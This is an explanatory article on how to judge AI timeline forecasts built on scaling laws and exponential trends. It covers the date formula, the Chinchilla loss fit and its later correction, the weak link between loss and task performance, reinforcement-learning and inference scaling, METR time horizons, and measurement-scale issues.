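# How to judge AI timeline forecasts that rest on scaling laws and exponential growth

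## How an argument gets from a trend to a date

An AI timeline claim gives a predicted date for artificial intelligence to reach a named milestone, or the probability that it will do so by a certain date. The milestone may be a score on a test, the ability to do a particular job, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Forecasters arrive at their dates in several ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, covers expert surveys, prediction markets, models built around computing power, and the extrapolation of measured trends.

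Extrapolation takes the fewest steps. The forecaster picks an indicator, estimates how fast it is rising, and calculates when it will cross a threshold. Costa (2026) describes the method this way in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, which began as an attempt to build such a forecast and became an audit of the public data. Costa calls a dated forecast a "composite scientific claim", meaning that the date is meaningful only if several separate claims hold.

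### What the trends measure

Most of the trends concern language models, AI systems that learn by predicting text. During training, a model assigns probabilities to what comes next in a passage. The loss is its average penalty, which is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the text that actually came next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce the loss. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, and the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

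Users care about what a model can do rather than its loss, so researchers also test finished models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. On MMLU, a well-known benchmark of exam questions, accuracy rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024. But accuracy can't keep doubling, because it can't exceed 100%, and models now approach the maximum score on benchmarks quickly. Partly for that reason, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure with no built-in ceiling. This measure, the time horizon, was developed at the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes a person, at which a model has a 50% success rate.

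### Exponential growth and the logarithmic axis

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time, so the time it takes to double, called its doubling time, stays constant. Training compute that grows fivefold a year, for instance, doubles about every 5.2 months. Exponential growth can also be slow, although in everyday speech "exponential" often means fast. A savings account that pays 2% a year grows exponentially, with a doubling time of 35 years.

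On an ordinary graph, an exponential curve stays near the bottom for a long time and then rises steeply, which makes it hard to read. Forecasters therefore use a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Every doubling then has the same height, and exponential growth becomes a straight line, with a steeper slope for a shorter doubling time. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each model's time horizon against its release date and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Over the six years they studied, it grew from 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, a factor of 3,300.

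### Scaling laws contain no dates

Arguments about timelines often appeal to scaling laws, which are different from the line just described. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) defines scaling laws by the drop in prediction loss that comes from a larger model, more training data or more computation. Researchers estimate a scaling law by training models of different sizes and fitting a curve to the results. The curve is usually a power law, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as nearly straight on logarithmic axes once one subtracts a floor below which the loss will not go. For language models the slope is often shallow, so a large increase in compute may reduce loss only modestly.

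A scaling law does not depend on the date when the models were trained. With enough machines, a laboratory could train the whole family of models in one week and get the same law. A time trend, by contrast, relates a measure of AI to the date, as the time-horizon line does.

Suppose a scaling law shows that reaching a target loss requires 1,000 times today's training compute. The target is 4.3 years away if compute grows fivefold a year, and ten years away if it only doubles each year. The scaling law is the same in both cases, and only the assumed growth rate of compute differs. Lu (2026) makes this point in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, calling the classical law "static" because it gives the compute required for a given loss but not the growth rate needed to convert that requirement into years.

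The choice of that rate can move the forecast date by years. Lu converts two published measurements of efficiency into doublings per year. The fall in computation needed to reach a fixed level of image recognition gives 0.75, and the fall in the price of running a language model at a fixed benchmark score gives about 4.1. A thousandfold gain takes 13 years at the lower rate and about two and a half at the higher rate. Lu warns that the two figures measure different things, so a forecaster has to show that the chosen rate applies to the resource in question.

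Time trends have the opposite gap, since they give dates without identifying causes. The time-horizon line would look the same whether it came from bigger training runs, better algorithms or more practice on programming tasks, so we can't tell from the line alone what would happen if spending on compute slowed. Joining the two kinds of curve requires models with public figures for both compute and capability, and there are few. Of the 62 systems Costa selected for his audit, seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon.

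### The date formula

Once a forecaster has a time trend with a constant doubling time, the date follows from one line of arithmetic. The ratio of the threshold to the present value shows how much growth remains. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio, written log2, turns it into a number of doublings, and each doubling takes one doubling time:

time remaining = doubling time × log2(threshold / present value)

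If a hypothetical measure stands at 10 and doubles every 6 months, it must grow 100-fold to reach a threshold of 1,000. That takes log2(100), or about 6.64, doublings, which at 6 months each is about 40 months.

The forecast date is more sensitive to errors in the doubling time than to errors in the threshold. Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10,000, adds 3.3 doublings, or 20 months, to the wait. Lengthening the doubling time from 6 months to 9 also adds 20 months, because the change applies to every doubling still to come. A careful forecaster uses ranges for both inputs. With a doubling time between 5 and 8 months and a threshold between 300 and 3,000, the invented milestone is anywhere from 25 to 66 months away.

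The same calculation applies to the forecast by Kwa and colleagues, which sets its threshold at one month of human work, or 167 hours. That is about 91 times o3's 110 minutes, or 6.5 doublings. At 207 days per doubling, reaching the threshold takes 3.7 years from o3's release in April 2025, which gives a date around the end of 2028. The paper's central estimate is mid-2029. Most of the gap probably comes from the starting point. o3 is above the long-run trend line, and extending that line means starting from the line's own value, which would be nearer one hour here, rather than from the latest record.

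The date also depends on which years of data the trend is fitted to. On its original set of tasks, METR (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period and 165 days for models from 2023 onwards. Over 6.5 doublings, this difference moves the date by more than six months.

### The four premises

The arithmetic is rarely where a forecast fails. It takes for granted four premises, and every argument from a trend to a date needs all of them:

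1. The measure tracks what matters for the milestone.
2. The fitted curve is the right one for the data.
3. The trend will last long enough to reach the threshold.
4. A stated threshold marks the milestone, and there is a reason for putting it there.

In the invented case, if the measure does not track what matters, it can reach 1,000 on schedule without anything important happening. This is a concern with AI, where Sarma and colleagues consider it unclear how the things researchers can measure, such as loss and benchmark scores, relate to general intelligence. On its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR also warns that a horizon of eight hours would not mean AI can automate all jobs, in part because METR's test tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while most paid work is messier.

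Even if the measure is sound, assuming the wrong curve can give the wrong date. If growth is superexponential, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, the measure reaches 1,000 in about 30 months instead of the 40 it takes under exponential growth. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that looks exponential early on and later levels off. If growth follows a sigmoid with a ceiling of 800, the measure never reaches 1,000. A short run of early data may fit all three curves about equally well.

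Unlike the second premise, which concerns the fit to past data, the third concerns the future. An exponential curve can fit every data point so far and still fail to fit new ones, because money or chips run short or a new method changes the pace. If growth in the invented case stops after two years, the measure stays at 160. The date is also arbitrary unless someone can explain why the milestone corresponds to 1,000 rather than 300 or 10,000.

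Kwa and colleagues address each heading, so a reader can see exactly which claims to dispute. They measured the time horizon and tested whether the trend also appears on messier tasks. They compared an exponential curve with alternatives. They made their date conditional on the trend continuing, and listed what might speed it up or slow it down. They gave two reasons for their threshold, one of which is that a new employee starts to be useful after roughly a month. They also reported an 80% interval about two years wide, and warned that it leaves out most of their uncertainty, which comes from future changes in the trend and the difference between their tasks and real work.

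The argument needs all four premises, so someone who is 80% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41% sure that all four are true. The remaining 59% is the chance that at least one premise is false, not the chance that the milestone will come late. A wrong curve or a threshold set too high can also mean that it comes early.

### A sentence with its premises missing

Claims like "AI is improving exponentially, so it will match experts by 2029" are common. This one gives no measure of improvement, no doubling time and no reason to expect the growth to last until 2029. "Improving" could refer to loss, benchmark scores, time horizon or sales. Without a doubling time, "exponentially" is compatible with any date. A hundredfold rise takes 40 months if the doubling time is six months, and more than 13 years if it is two years.

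The threshold "match experts" doesn't specify which experts AI must match, at what work, or how reliably. The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Published claims can have some of the same gaps. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extrapolates a seven-month doubling time to predict AI "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030". The claim has a curve and a rate, and the arithmetic is correct, since 5,000 is a little over 12 doublings, or about seven years. But seven months is also the doubling time of METR's horizon, which measures task length, and a model that can handle tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as capable in general. The figure of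 5,000 also doesn't correspond to a milestone. The paper adds that it remains to be seen whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

### Argued forecasts and handwaves

A forecast counts as argued when its premises are stated, supported and open to refutation. It is a handwave when it lacks a premise it needs or relies on one that no evidence could refute. A missing premise is easier to spot, because an irrefutable one can look like an answer. The claim that "progress may pause, but the exponential always resumes" addresses whether the trend will last, but no slowdown, however long, would count against it. A threshold has the same defect if the forecaster redefines "expert level" each time a model reaches it. A doubling time of 207 days can be refuted, because it implies that the horizon grows about 3.4-fold a year. If the horizon merely doubled over the next two years, that would be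 strong evidence against it.

Whether a forecast is argued or handwaved does not determine whether it turns out right. Someone who expects rain tomorrow because it is Tuesday has no argument, but it may still rain. Finding a flaw in an argument for 2029 removes whatever support that argument seemed to give, and the reader then has to rely on the other evidence. The flaw is no reason to think that AI will fall short of experts in 2029, which is also a timeline claim and needs the same four premises. "Every exponential levels off in the end, so AI will stall before it matches experts" is as much a handwave as the sentence it answers, because it gives no measure, no estimate of where the ceiling lies, and no reason to think the ceiling is below the level of an expert.

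## What a scaling law does and does not predict

A scaling law predicts the loss a model should reach with a given amount of compute. Timeline claims are about what models can do, so an argument based on a scaling law must also infer ability from loss. There is good evidence for the prediction of loss, but the inference from loss to ability is much less reliable.

### How researchers fitted the laws

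In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many language models on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion (a token is a word or part of a word). Loss fell as a power of model size, data and compute, as long as none of the three was in short supply. The exponent for compute was 0.050, so each doubling of compute lowered the loss by about 3.4%, and this relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. They saw no sign of the trend flattening, but noted that it would have to flatten before the loss reached zero.

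The law also implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which drew on over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters, found instead that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. Part of the disagreement came from the learning-rate schedule, which controls how quickly the parameters change during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model, which made training on less data look less effective than it is. Their curves still fitted very well, so a good fit doesn't rule out a fault in the experimental set-up.

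Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to accurately predict the model's final loss on internal code that was kept out of the training data. This is better evidence than a close fit to old results, because OpenAI made the prediction before it knew the result. But the small models used the same training methods as GPT-4, so the result provides little evidence about how well a scaling law holds when the methods change.

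### The Chinchilla formula, term by term

Hoffmann and colleagues wrote the loss L as a sum of three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants, which the researchers fitted to their results.

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because most sentences can continue in more than one way. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text for a limited number of steps. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

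For Chinchilla, the size term is about 0.083 and the data term is about 0.163. Adding the floor gives a loss of about 1.94. Making both N and D ten times larger takes 100 times the compute, because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. The size term shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34, or 2.2, to 0.038, and the data term by a factor of 10^0.28, or 1.9, to 0.086. The loss is then about 1.81.

The hundredfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by only 6%, to 1.81, but it halves the reducible loss, the part above the floor, from about 0.25 to 0.12. We can't tell from the formula which of these figures matters more for what the model can do. If compute grows fivefold a year, the increase takes just under three years, so the forecaster can predict only when the loss will reach 1.81.

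### Faults in the published fit

The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published were at least partly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points from a published graph and fitted the same formula again. The published constants did not match the data well. Their confidence intervals were also so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500.

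There were two causes. The fitting program stopped before it found the best values, which the original team has confirmed. The paper also rounded its constants, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

The practical advice still holds under the corrected formula, which gives about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used. The published formula implied about 70. With the corrected constants, the hundredfold increase in compute lowers loss from 1.97 to 1.89 and cuts the reducible part by 56%, which is similar to the result with the published constants.

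A forecast that depended on the exact loss would be less reliable, because the corrected floor is 1.82 rather than 1.69. Suppose a milestone requires a loss of 1.81. Reaching it takes 100 times Chinchilla's compute under the published formula, but is impossible under the corrected one because 1.81 is below the floor. The standard error on the corrected floor is 0.03, so the data can't settle which answer is right. The two formulas give similar losses for Chinchilla itself, 1.94 and 1.97, but they diverge at the larger amounts of compute that forecasts are about.

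### From loss to performance on tasks

OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that work. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The predictions were very accurate for the one group that the GPT-4 Technical Report plots and nearly as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

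OpenAI's method works only on problems that every model, including the small ones, solves at least once in a large number of attempts. Forecasts of new abilities are mostly about problems that the small models never solve, so there is no curve to extend.

Even on simpler tests, loss can be a poor guide. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for where predictability disappears. For five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, they followed the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score. The calculation starts with the probability the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. It then keeps only the options listed in the question and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%. The model gets the point if the correct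 option has the highest probability.

For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the result at each stage of scoring correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions at the first stage, but for only about 40% after the models' probabilities were rescaled to the listed options. Converting the probabilities into right and wrong answers weakened the correlation further.

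To predict accuracy on multiple-choice questions, a forecaster has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options change with scale, as well as the probability of the correct one. Suppose that a small model gives the correct option a probability of 10% and the most tempting wrong one 8%, and that a larger model gives them 20% and 25%. The larger model has a lower loss because it gives the correct option a higher probability, but it gets the question wrong while the small model gets it right.

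Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often performance followed a smooth, predictable curve as loss fell. It did on 18 tasks (39%). On the rest, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, or showed no clear trend.

The 61% figure partly reflects how researchers ran the tests, so it doesn't show that 61% of abilities are unpredictable in principle. Lourie and colleagues compared two sets of experiments on ten tasks, and the results for some tasks differed between the sets. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell irregularly in one set and followed a clean scaling law in the other. BoolQ, a reading test, showed no trend in one set because the models' losses were too close together. A forecaster still can't assume that a task belongs to the predictable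 39% without checking.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a mixed record for laws that predict task scores, but points to a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that loss corresponds to capability as long as the training text stays the same, even if the model's size and design change. By contrast, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes large differences in reasoning and instruction-following among models trained with similar amounts of compute. A laboratory that keeps its data fixed can therefore learn a lot about capability from loss, but a timeline claim usually covers many developers over several years, and their data will change.

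Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier work in which performance on individual tasks was hard to predict, but the average over dozens of benchmarks followed a clearer trend. A forecast of an average score is therefore more reliable than a forecast of one ability, although many milestones depend on a single ability.

### Smooth loss and sudden gains

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Small models score near zero, and then at some size scores rise sharply. Researchers call these abilities emergent. The sudden jump can come from the way a test is scored, so it doesn't by itself prove that AI progress is unpredictable, although people sometimes take it as proof.

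A formula from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, makes this easy to see. Suppose that a task has many steps, that a model gets each step right with probability p, and that one mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of completing n steps is p^n. The length of task that the model completes with probability s is then

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s set at one half, four models of increasing accuracy compare as follows.

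| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing a 50-step task | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 steps |

Accuracy per step makes progress look as if it has nearly stopped, because the last improvement is less than one percentage point. On the 50-step task, the same models go from very poor to fairly good as accuracy per step rises from 95% to 99%. The length of task they can complete rises about tenfold each time the error rate falls tenfold, with no plateau or jump. So we can't conclude much from a plateau or a jump on a benchmark until we know how the benchmark turns errors into a score.

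However, changing the score doesn't always remove the surprise. Lourie and colleagues note that some abilities still look emergent under other metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues tried the Brier score, which uses the model's probabilities instead of marking each answer right or wrong, but this did not restore the link between score and compute. If a milestone is all-or-nothing, such as a working program or a correct proof, the jump is what matters, even if a smoother score would have given earlier warning.

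### Are the returns diminishing?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from scaling laws. In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he calls them proof of "poor but predictable scaling". His main argument inverts Kaplan's exponent. If loss is inversely proportional to compute to the power 0.050, the compute needed to cut the loss by some factor grows as the 20th power of that factor. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

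The usual graphs make this hard to notice, because both axes are logarithmic and the loss axis covers a much narrower range than the compute axis. The history of OpenAI's models also fits Ord's description. GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. Ord cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to about a third each year, but he argues that this reduction applies at every point on the curve and doesn't make the curve less steep.

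Ord's calculation that halving the loss takes a million times the compute is arithmetically correct, but it measures loss from zero, which no model can reach. Under the Chinchilla formula, the total loss of 1.94 can never halve because the floor is 1.69, but the reducible loss, the part above that floor, halves with 100 times the compute. Whether scaling looks hopeless or merely expensive therefore depends on which loss is measured. We can't judge from either measure whether the expense is worthwhile without knowing how loss relates to ability.

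The phrase "diminishing returns" causes confusion because scaling laws already predict diminishing returns. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a one-line note on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, suggests that the phrase should mean doing worse than the known power laws predict. By that definition, a new model that costs ten times as much and has a slightly lower loss is not evidence of a slowdown if its loss matches what the power law predicts.

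The main reply to Ord is that small reductions in loss have brought large gains in ability. For example, Gopher and Chinchilla used the same compute, and the published formula gives them losses of 1.99 and 1.94, a difference of 3%. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, the exam benchmark, over seven percentage points more than Gopher.

Sinha and colleagues similarly argue that a test of single steps can miss most of the benefit of scale on long tasks. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many common words, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The models did not have to plan or know anything, so any failure was in carrying out simple steps. All but the smallest got the first step right almost every time, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns.

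The same experiments showed that the formula for H is too simple. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem. When the task required many steps in one turn, GPT-5 completed over 2,100, while DeepSeek-V3, answering without written reasoning, failed at four. So some of the largest gains on long tasks came from reasoning before answering, which the laws for loss do not describe.

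Suppose, as a rough calculation, that errors per step fell in proportion to the reducible loss. Then 100 times the compute would halve the errors and double the length of task a model can complete. With compute growing fivefold a year, that length would double in nearly three years. If we also count better algorithms, using the twelvefold annual growth in effective compute that Ord cites, it would double in about 1.9 years. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon actually doubled every 207 days. There is no evidence that errors fall in proportion to the loss. Either they fall much faster, or most of the growth in time horizons comes from something other than larger pretraining runs and the efficiency gains in Ord's figure. We can't determine which from a scaling law for loss.

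The reply also doesn't establish that a low enough loss would bring every ability. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical program that stores all its training text in a table and predicts the most common continuation. With enough text, its loss would also fall towards the floor, but nobody could build AGI this way because the amount of text required would be impossibly large. Anyone who argues from falling loss to AGI therefore needs to add that a practical amount of data and compute can achieve the necessary loss. The essay also notes that even GPT-1 was better than people at predicting the next word, so a model can match humans on loss without matching them in ability.

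Ord accepts much of this. He writes that progress over time has been impressive even if progress per unit of resources has not, and that real-world benefits may grow much faster than technical measures. The remaining dispute is largely about how long developers can keep multiplying the resources they use, which depends on money, chips and data.

### Reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use

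The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now add a long stage of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They also let models use more compute when answering a question (inference compute), mostly by writing out long chains of reasoning. The formula L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β includes neither RL nor inference compute, so forecasters need separate evidence on how performance scales with each.

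For RL, the largest public study is by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on it (a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one AI chip). They measured the share of unseen mathematics problems that a model solved and found that a sigmoid fitted better than a power law:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

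R₀ is the pass rate before RL, C is the compute used for RL, and A is the ceiling on the pass rate. C_mid is the compute needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For example, a hypothetical model that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with B equal to 1 and C_mid equal to 10,000 GPU-hours, would reach 40% after 10,000 GPU-hours and 56% after 100,000. Another tenfold increase in compute would add only about three percentage points.

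Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicted the next 50,000 closely. They extrapolated over only a doubling of compute, whereas OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss over a factor of 10,000. The ceiling also depends on the training recipe. A small engineering change, to the numerical precision of one calculation, raised it from 52% to 61%, so a forecaster who had extended the old curve would have put the ceiling too low.

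It is also unclear how far gains from RL on one kind of task extend to others. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Qwen model and a Gemma model trained on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Training often increased the number of problems a model solved on its first attempt but reduced the number it solved within 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues also found that the reliability of a fitted RL curve depends on the training data and the subject tested. An RL curve for mathematics is therefore weak evidence of when AI will be able to do some other job.

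Inference compute has its own regularities. The simplest way to use more of it is to let a model attempt a task repeatedly. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which the negative logarithm of the chance of at least one success falls as a power of the number of attempts. If a model succeeds 10% of the time on a single attempt and the exponent is 0.5, then 100 attempts give it about a 79% chance of succeeding at least once. This only helps if someone can tell which attempt succeeded, which is easy for a program with automatic tests and hard for a business plan.

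Test scores now depend on how much compute a model can use per question, as well as on the model itself. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that scores at a fixed compute budget only partly show what the best models can do, and that they may miss more as models improve. If testers raise the budget over time, the trend in scores will reflect both better models and more compute per question.

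Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) compares scaling inference compute with scaling RL compute, using charts that OpenAI released for its first reasoning models. The charts show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while multiplying RL compute by 100 raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take 10,000 times the RL compute.

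Scaling up RL was nevertheless cheap at first because developers had started with so little of it. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, using ten times more raises the total training bill by about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the bill by 5.5. Ord estimates that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need about a million times more RL compute, and concludes that cheap progress from RL will soon end.

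Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the figure of 10,000 comes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Better methods can also change the slope. The recipe of Khatri and colleagues climbs more than twice as steeply as a common older method, although at much smaller scales than OpenAI's. The price of a fixed level of ability also falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. In April 2025 a model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and by December another model needed about 5 million. These are good reasons to distrust Ord's exact ratio. The falling price does less to undermine his forecast, because it applies to abilities that models already have, and a milestone date depends on when they first gain new ones.

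In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), a February online exchange with readers, Ord expects the boost that scaling gives to AI progress to fall by about half, with appreciable slowing in 2027 or later, unless developers find a new way to turn compute into ability. He is neutral on whether the pretraining laws will keep holding, which is consistent with his forecast because a law can remain exact while the next step along it becomes too expensive. But he doesn't say how to measure the slowdown, and he wouldn't be surprised if METR's time horizons kept rising, partly because of extra spending on inference. Another year of rising time horizons would therefore not refute his forecast, and he doesn't name a result that would.

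## Checking what the vertical axis measures

Researchers can measure loss precisely, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do, so many forecasters extrapolate performance on tasks instead. The best-known measure of this performance is METR's time horizon. A forecaster has to know whether the ability that matters for the milestone rises with the time horizon, and by how much. That depends on how METR calculates the time horizon.

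### From timed tasks to a trend line

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, times them, and uses a program to score their work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a re-analysis of METR's public data, describes about four attempts per task as typical. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas an ordinary average would make it two and a half. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid times, so it used an expert's estimate.

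METR then runs each AI model on the tasks, usually six times each, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log2(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the task's length in human minutes. A higher α means a stronger model, and a higher β means that the chance of success falls faster as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. At that point the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

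A hypothetical model with α = 6 and β = 1 has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes. The curve gives it a 73% chance of completing a 32-minute task and a 27% chance on a 128-minute one, and its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes. A second model with α = 3 and β = 0.5 has the same 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon is about 9 minutes. A forecaster who needs reliable work therefore can't infer the 80% horizon from the 50% horizon. In METR's first test of Claude Opus 4.5, for example, the 50% horizon was nearly five hours and the 80% horizon was 27 minutes.

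The last step is to fit a straight line to the horizons, plotted on a logarithmic axis against release dates. Nguyen and Fithian note that the method calculates the horizons without using the dates, so the steady rise over time is a finding rather than an assumption. This doesn't settle whether another curve would fit the points equally well.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, though people often take it for the length of time an AI can work on its own. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another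 third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Gregory Lewis argued in an August 2026 essay that nobody can support the claim that AI ability is growing exponentially, because the claim requires a scale with equal units and AI ability has no such scale. People can easily draw that conclusion from a chart of time horizons because the chart measures in minutes, which are easy to multiply.

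An ordinal scale gives only an order. If one pupil gets six out of ten on a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but the scores don't justify calling them 50% better. On an interval scale, equal steps represent equal amounts. Going from 1°C to 2°C is as much warming as going from 2°C to 3°C, but 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as Kelvin, also has a true zero, so multiplication makes sense. A forecaster needs an interval scale to show that progress is speeding up, and a ratio scale to call a system "twice as capable" or growth "exponential", because both terms describe multiplication.

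The same number can be on different scales depending on what someone uses it to measure. A test score of six is 50% more marks than a score of four, so scores are a ratio scale of marks, but they are only an ordinal scale of mathematical ability. Lewis's sporting examples show that we can safely read a ratio of measurements as a ratio of abilities when the measurement closely matches the ability. A stopwatch measures running speed almost exactly, so someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is roughly half as fast as a professional sprinter. Faster runners also tend to be better footballers, all else equal, but how much faster Zinedine Zidane ran than other players doesn't measure how much better he was.

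An ordinal scale is a problem because any transformation that preserves the order is as legitimate as the original scale. Suppose four models, released a year apart, score 10, 20, 40 and 80 on some measure.

| Model | Measure | Its logarithm (base 2) | Logarithm of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3.32 | 1.73 |
| B | 20 | 4.32 | 2.11 |
| C | 40 | 5.32 | 2.41 |
| D | 80 | 6.32 | 2.66 |

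The models are in the same order in all three columns, but progress accelerates in the first, is steady in the second and slows in the third. If the measure captures only the order of the models' abilities and not the size of the gaps between them, the data don't support any one of these descriptions over the others.

### One picture on two axes

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. A chart of the leading models' ECI scores rises in a nearly straight line, while a chart of their time horizons in minutes curves steeply upwards. Lewis points out that the two charts show nearly the same thing, even though people cite the first as evidence of steady progress and the second as evidence of an explosion.

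Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows a logistic curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the full set of results. When a = 1, a model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, one that scores 50% is level with it, and one that scores 88% is two units above it.

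METR's curve has the same form as Epoch AI's formula, with C as the logarithm of the model's horizon and D as the logarithm of the task's length. A fixed gain in ECI should therefore multiply the horizon by a fixed factor, and Lewis reports that ECI and the logarithm of the horizon correlate well. The two charts don't contradict each other, and someone who switches between them to argue for faster or slower progress has changed only the axis.

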